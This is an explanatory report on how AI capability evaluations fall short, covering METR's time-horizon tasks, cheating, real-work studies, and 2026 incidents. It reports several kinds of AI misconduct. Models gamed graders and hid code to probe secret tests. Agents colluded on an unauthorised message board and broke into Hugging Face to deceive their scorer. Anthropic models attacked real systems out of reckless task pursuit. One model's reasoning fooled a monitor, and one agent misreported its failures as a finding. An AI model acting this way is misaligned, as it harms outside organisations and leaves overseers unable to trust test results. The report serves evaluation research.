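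An audit of the tasks and grader also wouldn't reveal weak elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test called CyberSecEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The original tasks and grader could have passed an audit, and the 5% score would still have greatly understated what the model could do.

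## METR's software tasks, a suite that models outgrew

A suite can become too easy even when its tasks are sound, its grading is careful and its elicitation is thorough. METR's software tasks are the best-documented example. In March 2025 METR used them to estimate the length of the tasks the strongest models could complete, measured by the time a person would need, and the resulting chart became one of the best known in AI. By June 2026 METR could no longer use the tasks to set an upper limit on the newest models' abilities, which is necessary for a rule-out claim.

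### From human times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the time people take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It does not indicate how long a model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

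The tasks came from RE-Bench, HCAST and a set of 66 shorter ones. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, usually about four times per task, with much the same instructions and tools as the model. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to an unusually slow attempt. For example, the geometric mean of 30, 60 and 120 minutes is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70. A model then attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

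METR next fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success $p$ to the human time $t$. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula as

$$\log\left(\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the model's ability and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

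Suppose the fit gives a model $\alpha = 4.2$ and $\beta = 0.6$, with time in minutes. The model's horizon is $2^7$, or 128 minutes. The same curve gives it an 86% chance of success on a task that takes a person 16 minutes, 66% on a one-hour task and 37% on a four-hour task.

OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes on the original tasks. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if this trend continued and the results carried over to real work, AI systems could within five years automate many software tasks that take people a month.

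### Success rates other than 50%

A model that fails half the time is of limited use to an employer. The model in the example succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 26 minutes, a fifth of its headline horizon, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes a similar gap in METR's own results. In a January 2026 note for METR on common misreadings of the chart, Thomas Kwa, first author on the original paper, points out that some tasks are worth handing over only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

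METR cannot measure reliability as high as 99%. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. A model that is 99% reliable would fail about three of the 300. With only 30 tasks, it would probably pass them all, but so would a model that is 98% reliable. Nearly all the tasks would also have to be free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would have to put every model's 99% horizon at zero.

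In safety testing, the success rate that matters may be well below 50%, because an attacker can try many times and may need to succeed only once. The model in the example has a 10% chance of succeeding on tasks of about 27 hours. If its attempts were independent, it would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

A model's runs at the same task are not independent, though. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. METR saw the same pattern with GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure does not distinguish these groups, although an attacker could get a great deal done with the tasks GPT-5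 always completes and would gain little by repeating those it always fails.

### Too few long tasks

The first suite had about 170 tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less. Critics objected that only 14 took between one and four hours, where the best models' horizons lay for most of 2025. One or two extra successes in that range could raise a model's horizon noticeably, and a developer could get them by training on the few kinds of task there, even if it wasn't trying to raise the horizon. Kwa says the number of tasks was fine at first but was becoming a problem, and that METR had kept it small because tasks were so expensive to build and time.

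In January 2026 METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks. Human times for 29% of them were unobtainable or invalid, often because too few people succeeded, so METR used an expert's figure instead. These gaps were most common among the long tasks, which mattered most for the newest models. About a month later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the suite as "now nearly saturated".

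The effect was already visible in the margins of error. METR's December 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR calculates these intervals by drawing many random samples from its tasks and refitting the curve to each. A strong model fails mainly on the longest tasks, so a sample that happens to include few of those failures produces a very long estimated horizon. The short tasks do little to constrain the estimate, because the model would solve nearly all of them whether its horizon was 10 hours or 60.

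*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how quickly the models reached this range. In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative, but did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally because it relied on few long tasks, and the human completion times for many of them were guesses.

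On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The suite contained some longer tasks, up to about 30 hours according to Nguyen and Fithian, but apparently too few to reliably estimate the task length at which such a model succeeds half the time.

### Mythos 5 and the missing upper limit

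Before Anthropic released its next model, Mythos 5, in June, METR (2026) tried a quicker approach by running the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. If a model fails most of the hardest tasks, evaluators can put an upper bound on its ability without running the easier ones. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests.

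METR concluded that it could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities and would need to develop more hard tasks. It still judged the model "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" on leading projects lasting several weeks.

That judgement drew on several weaker kinds of evidence. The results were consistent with a model roughly on the existing trend, as was the little further information Anthropic supplied. METR had also seen Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. In a more open-ended research task, the model chose poorly which measures of success to pursue and which information to put first. These weaknesses are relevant, but METR could not say how often they would stop a real project. It said a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

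### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

The same month, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual simple scaffold. Longer tasks would not necessarily solve this problem. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

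METR normally counts such runs as failures. METR also calculated what would happen under two other rules:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None reported |

The estimate changes more than twentyfold depending on how cheating is scored, though the model's behaviour is the same in every row. Counting a cheat as a failure may make the estimate too low, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success makes the estimate too high if the shortcut needed much less skill than the task.

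Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five and a half years of work, at 167 working hours a month. The lower estimate of 11.3 hours has a much narrower interval, but that interval assumes METR's rule is correct and so leaves out the largest source of doubt.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, so METR did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or had reached the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust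 formal oversight.

The figures also depend on how much cheating METR can find. It uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then check. Any cheat they miss counts as a success and lengthens the horizon. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR would be more concerned if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

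METR adds that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. So a developer and an outside evaluator could get different horizons for the same model on the same tasks, even if both followed METR's rule.

### The November 2026 update

METR revisited the chart in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The team added tasks that were more open-ended, and others that it estimated would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

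On tasks with checkable answers, models were still improving exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Task length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a rate that gives tenfold growth in a year. The original rate, one doubling every seven months, gives a little more than threefold.

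Models did worse on work that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and reportedly considered none of them useful, though that verdict does not show how close any of them came. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

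These tasks better match the danger METR worries about, since an AI system that took over a laboratory's research would have to decide what was worth doing as well as write the code. They are also harder to use. People have to do some of the grading, which is slow and open to disagreement, and a result such as "not useful" cannot be converted into hours.

Developers can train a model more easily when a program can check the answer, which probably helps to explain the gap between the two kinds of task. If so, the gap may narrow once developers find a way to reward good judgement. An evaluator who relies on the gap to rule out automated research would have to keep checking that it still exists.

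### What a software horizon leaves out

METR measured its horizons on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and Kwa warns that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. When METR applied the method to existing tests in other fields, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only one to three minutes on such tasks.

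The time a task takes people does not always predict how hard it is for models, either. OpenAI found no correlation between how much a programming job in SWE-Lancer paid and how often a model succeeded at it. Pay should roughly reflect the hours involved, and Kwa does not know why it did not predict success.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that many of the software tasks are unrealistic. METR largely accepts this. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, whereas most jobs draw on earlier conversations and knowledge of a particular project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours, since someone familiar with the project would be faster. Models also do worse on METR's messier tasks, and they do worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

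Automatic grading adds to the problem, because any task that a program can grade can also serve as a training environment. Kwa concludes that to avoid overestimating real-world ability, METR would have to build more realistic environments than the AI companies do, which is hard. This is Sutskever's objection applied to an evaluation suite, and keeping the test tasks private does not fully answer it.

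Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the resulting error is very large. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is indirect because Naam inferred the METR figures from the models' scores on a general capability index. The gap is stronger evidence against using the chart to forecast how soon AI will automate research than against METR's measurements of the tasks it ran.

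A low score on clean, well-specified tasks can still support a rule-out claim, since the model will probably do no better on messy versions of them. That reasoning fails once the model passes the clean tasks, because the evaluator then has to argue that messiness alone will make it fail.

### A sturdier trend than any single estimate

Kwa's main reply to the critics is that the original paper set out to estimate a growth rate, and that this rate is much more reliable than any one model's horizon. A simple calculation supports this.

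If GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a horizon of 3 seconds, and Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours seven years later, as METR estimates, then horizons doubled about every 6.1 months. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, but there were so many doublings that using either end only changes the doubling time to 6.7 or 5.2 months.

This uncertainty matters a great deal over a short period. Between o3 in April 2025 and Opus 4.6 ten months later, the central estimates imply a doubling time of 3.7 months, but the same interval for Opus 4.6 is consistent with doubling times from 1.9 to 6.5 months. METR's own estimates are better than this because it fits its trend to more than two models. Even so, the evidence that growth has been exponential since 2019 is stronger than the evidence for how much it has sped up.

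*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a similar result by varying the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but individual horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because someone giving up after several hours is evidence that the task takes longer. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than average by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

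An error that affects all horizons equally shifts the whole chart up or down without changing the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length changes the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. If it had, those tasks would look shorter than they are and growth would look slower. Kwa passes on a related warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no measured times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

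Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the chart represent equal progress. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI models from their successes and failures, then compared it with the time humans needed. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely changed. A model therefore needed only a small improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but a much larger improvement to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

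This correction mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the new curves nearly match those from the standard method, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. But they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than a day. A modest improvement could look like a leap from days to weeks if difficulty levels off there, while even a large one could barely show in the results if difficulty rises more steeply.

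The trend is reliable enough to help with planning for the next few years, but a release decision requires an estimate for a single model, which is less reliable. When METR's tasks failed to bound the capabilities of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, METR used the trend as part of its case that neither was far ahead of expectations. That is a sensible guess about most new models, but a safety test most needs to catch a model that has jumped well ahead of the trend, and the trend cannot identify that model.

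## Comparisons with real work and incidents outside the tests

By late 2026 evaluators had a good deal of evidence from outside the tests to check how well their suites predicted real-world results. The models that led the benchmark rankings still fell short of what employers expect in ordinary work, although they made some researchers much faster. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into real organisations' systems while taking cyber tests, behaviour that a passing score does not record.

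### Would maintainers accept the code?

In a real project, even if a fix passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a maintainer would still have to review it and decide whether to merge it into the code. To measure how much difference this review makes, METR (2026) paid four active maintainers of three projects in the suite to review 296 fixes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The fixes covered 95 of the suite's 500 problems. Reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written a fix, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

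Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR then divided each model's merge rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the automatic grader's scores were about 24 points higher than the maintainers'. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass the tests.

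Some of the rejected fixes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem. The share of attempts the maintainers accepted could also understate progress. It barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality.

The models had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and try again. METR expects that better prompting could remove many of the faults, so the gap partly reflects how the models were prompted. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any fix that failed the tests. A check of 27 problems found one exception. However, OpenAI's audit found many unfair tests among the hardest problems, so the gap may be somewhat smaller than measured. All five models are now more than a year old.

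### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tests newer models on five categories of tasks that its staff do regularly, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Epoch judges the results with a rubric, a list of requirements that it would also apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best of six models in the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The same two models led Epoch's index of benchmark results, with 164 and 166 points (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In November, Hong (2026) tested the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Fable 5.2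 and GPT-6.2 Astra were by then at the top of the index, but none of the six models met the employee standard.

A model that scores 65% may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements it met may be the easier ones. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every October task if an employee had submitted it. When Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A program that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report could easily have passed this work.

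Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that called for judgement, the same pattern METR found in its November update. They are also improving. Epoch dropped its basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Because the 65% average leaves out tasks that models have mastered, it probably understates how much of Epoch's work a model could do.

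AI systems fall further short on paid projects but are improving faster. The Remote Labor Index measures how often judges consider an AI system's work at least as good as a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the index first appeared. The newer models also had stronger scaffolds, so better models explain only part of the increase.

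### How much faster people work with AI

Work that an employer would send back can still save time if correcting it is quicker than starting over. But METR's best-known study of this question, using data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down by 20%. At the time, the best models could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own.

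That result is now out of date, and METR could not update it just by repeating the trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. An increasing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do any of their work without AI. If those developers gained the most from the tools, the trial would underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who volunteered, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. It considers the new data an unreliable guide and has changed the design.

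METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a November 2026 pilot that avoided the first problem by giving every participant an AI model, either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program, which fine-tunes a model, run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

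The pilot is good evidence that the stronger model's advantage carried over to people working with it. It compares one model with another, so it does not show how much faster people work with either model than without AI. The result also comes from a single task with an easily measured outcome, and Epoch's trial suggests that models do best on such tasks.

A researcher also does work that AI may speed up less. In July 2026 METR (2026) modelled this by dividing a researcher's time between coding and everything else. If coding took a share $\beta$ of the time before AI, and AI makes an hour of coding $g$ times as productive, the researcher's overall uplift is

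$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\,\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work. Suppose coding took half the time and AI makes it four times as productive. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, $\sigma$ is 0 and the uplift is only 1.6, because the other half takes as long as before. The uplift approaches 2 as $\sigma$ approaches 1, and when $\sigma$ is 2 it reaches 2.5.

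Nobody knows the right value for AI research, so METR calculated the uplift for a range of values. An eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic led one METR researcher to infer that the uplift there was more than twofold, but colleagues disagreed.

### Research acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic had relied partly on staff surveys to judge whether its models had reached its policy's threshold of two years of progress in one year. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the survey in it provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had found that people estimate such speedups badly. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before it could replace the researchers.

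According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR then spent eleven weeks investigating from inside Anthropic, ending in late October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, staffing, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

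The main measurement was Anthropic's index of benchmark results. METR estimated that since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks.

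Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that share applies to the increase in the pace of progress from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The index is built from tests, so the estimate has some of their faults. If developers have become better at training models for benchmarks, the index will rise faster even if research has not sped up that much. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, but it had evidence that outsiders lack, including scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much easier to miss in the results of public models alone.

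METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could share its broadest conclusions, but it added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to weigh it.

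The private material differed from the public account on at least one point. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

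The two sides of the threshold differ by only a few hundredths, far less than the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Test scores can overstate how well agents do real work, as field studies can show, and they were never designed to count the actions agents took in the incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation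 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

About 1,200 agents were working on separate tasks, each in its own sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain it. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one agent decided that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up an unauthorised shared message board. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the board and had found a general way to cheat on the test. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face.

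According to The Decoder, OpenAI at first reported that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. The investigators read the agents' recorded reasoning and found a different main motive. The agents already had a way to get the answers, but they worried that the automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating. They most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Their worry was mistaken, and came from reading the published paper about the test.

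A table of ExploitGym scores would have shown only whether each agent passed or failed. Even if the graders had caught every cheat, the table would not have shown that agents were dividing up work, sacrificing some of their runs to gather information for the others, or attacking an outside company. Testing the same model alone could not have revealed the cooperation. The investigators also found that the agents tried hard to disguise cheating from the scorer but only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, a limit on their dishonesty that the scores would not have shown.

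Most of the activity came from an unreleased model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%, so the incident is weak evidence about how often any public model would do the same.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After the OpenAI case, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. It disclosed three incidents on July 30. The review had missed some runs, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

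All four happened in tests that one outside partner, the security company Irregular, had built. The models had to find a hidden flag, and Anthropic's instructions told them that they had no internet access. Because of a configuration error, they did. Anthropic describes how they behaved once they were online:

| Model | What happened | How the model treated the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed | Repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation |
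| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided it was in a copy of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Acted after it could not abort its task |

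In July Anthropic called these events closer to operational failures, because the models said they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had withdrawn that explanation, after rerunning the models from midway through the incidents and changing what they saw. When researchers added clues that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to the models' reckless pursuit of the task and their tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue.

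Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* records that in July the company cautiously noted that only the most recent of the models had recognised a real target and stopped unprompted. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points, it usually kept attacking. The model may have stopped by luck the first time, and the incident alone could not have shown this.

Anthropic had seen no sign of behaviour this serious in its pre-release audits. Its tests had never combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the environment was real. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. An evaluator picking runs at random would have needed about 70,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one of the six. When Anthropic recreated the circumstances of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful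 action about 80% of the time. The behaviour was rare in the records because the circumstances were rare, and it would have looked almost nonexistent in a suite that left them out.

The configuration error does not explain all of the unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took them in AISI's testing, where it had internet access by design.

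### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves differently in tests gives evaluators a poor sample of its behaviour in use. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models are learning to detect when they are under evaluation, which leaves testers guessing how they would act elsewhere.

The effect can run in either direction. Let $h_T$ be the rate of harmful actions when a model believes it is in a test, $h_R$ the rate when it believes the situation is real, and $w$ how often it believes it is in a test. The rate an observer sees is

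$$h = w\,h_T + (1-w)\,h_R$$

Suppose the model recognises 90% of tests as tests and mistakes 5% of real situations for tests. If it is careful only when it thinks it is being tested, with $h_T$ at 1% and $h_R$ at 10%, the overall rate is 1.9% in tests and 9.6% in real use. If it does harm more readily when it thinks the situation is simulated, with $h_T$ at 30% and $h_R$ at 1%, the overall rate is 27% in tests and 2.5% in real use. To correct a test result, an evaluator has to know both how often the model recognises tests and what it does when it is mistaken.

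In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs. In every such run they first stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they voiced evaluation awareness in at least that share of runs. Anthropic is therefore cautious about the comparison with Mythos 5's 80%, because the results may not carry over to a situation that the models believe is real.

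In the original incidents, Anthropic's models made the opposite mistake and took real systems for a test. OpenAI's agents knew they were being tested but were wrong about what would lower their scores. These models either used their belief that they were in a test to excuse the harm or treated it as a reason to cause more, so a developer can't assume that a model will behave well when it suspects a test.

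What a model says about a test may also differ from what it believes. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual pieces of evidence without the rest of the transcript, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Counting statements such as "this is a simulation" is therefore only a rough guide to how often models recognise a test. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads models' reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

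### The limits of field evidence

Field evidence has a realism that test designers struggle to provide. The maintainers reviewed code for their own projects, and the models attacked real companies. But the samples are small and not random. METR recruited its four maintainers by unsolicited email, and Epoch tested models on the work of one research organisation. An incident enters the record only if a company looks for and recognises it, and Anthropic's first search missed one of four incidents.

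Companies also decide how much outsiders may examine. OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation, mostly during one week in July. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise the company's own systems after that week. The investigators could not examine either of these activities or judge whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. Chan told Axios that evaluators depend on companies to grant access voluntarily, so they have to "stay on their good side".

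METR has responded by asking companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has agreed to an eight-week METR investigation of its four incidents, with broad access to transcripts and staff and an option to extend.

Even with full access, incidents could prove only that a model can and will take an action in some circumstances. That is enough to refute a claim that it never would, but estimating how often it would do so elsewhere requires controlled reruns like Anthropic's, which bring back the problem of evaluation awareness.

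### How one score can be too high and too low

The studies of real work suggest that test scores overstate what models can do, and the incidents suggest that the scores don't reflect some of the danger. Both can be true of the same model on the same test, because usefulness and danger depend on different parts of the model's behaviour.

An employer needs work to be right in every important respect. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole result is acceptable only about 60% of the time. But a test that checks only one of those requirements would show a 95% success rate. A single bad run may be enough to cause harm, and a company that runs agents on a large scale gives rare behaviour many chances to occur. At the rate in Anthropic's records, a million similar test runs would include about 40 like those it disclosed.

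Some of the dangerous behaviour also came from failure at the assigned task. The agent that started the message board had concluded that it could not solve its problem legitimately, and Anthropic traced part of its trouble to an exercise with no permitted solution. A grader that checked only for legitimate solutions would have scored such runs as simple failures, even though the models were breaking into real systems. Persistence and skill at finding workarounds are useful when the workarounds are allowed, but pass marks on solvable tasks do not show what a model will do when workarounds are forbidden.

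METR's merge study gives a reason to discount coding scores when estimating how much useful work a model could do unaided. It would be a mistake to apply the same discount to cyber scores, because an attacker's code has to work but doesn't need to be clean or maintainable.

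## What the old record does and does not predict about safety evaluations

Agents trained on the old suites mostly failed to carry their skills over to new tasks. Safety evaluators also rely on suites of tasks, so it is tempting to conclude that their results mean little outside the test. The argument runs as follows:

1. Agents that did well on their training tasks often did badly on new ones.
2. Success in a suite is therefore weak evidence of ability outside it.
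3. Dangerous-capability suites resemble the old suites.
4. Failure in a dangerous-capability suite is therefore weak evidence of inability outside it.
5. Rule-out claims depend on such failures, so they are unreliable.

The experiments support the opening premise for agents that learned from scratch on a few hundred levels, though XLand and DeepSeek's synthetic environments are exceptions. The error in the argument is at step 4, where the subject changes from agents that passed to agents that failed.

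Suppose 100 agents take a test. Fifty pass, but only 10 of those can do a related task outside it, which is roughly the pattern in the old suites. The other 50 fail, and these numbers don't determine how many of them can do the outside task. If none can, every rule-out claim based on the test is correct. If five can, one claim in ten is wrong, which is a high error rate when the ability could enable severe harm. Poor transfer is compatible with both cases, so it isn't evidence for or against rule-out claims.

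Performance on one task can predict performance on another even when skills don't transfer between them, as long as agents that are good at one tend to be good at the other. For example, scores on five Atari games were enough to predict an algorithm's median score on 57, even though the algorithms generally learned each game from scratch. Poor transfer alone therefore doesn't show that failure at one task is a poor predictor of failure at another.

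Rule-out claims may still be unreliable for other reasons. Several failures in the old suites came from delays, poor settings or a ban on further practice, rather than from inability. These measurement errors matter more for safety testing than the failure to transfer does.

### How much a run of failures can rule out

Suppose a model has the same chance $p$ of succeeding at any task of a certain kind, and an evaluator gives it $n$ independent tasks. The model fails all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

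$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If an agent succeeds at none of 60 tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 4.9%. If the true rate were that high, an attacker with 100 similar targets could expect about five successes. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 tasks without a success, the same number of tasks that Thomas Kwa of METR gave for measuring a 99% time horizon.

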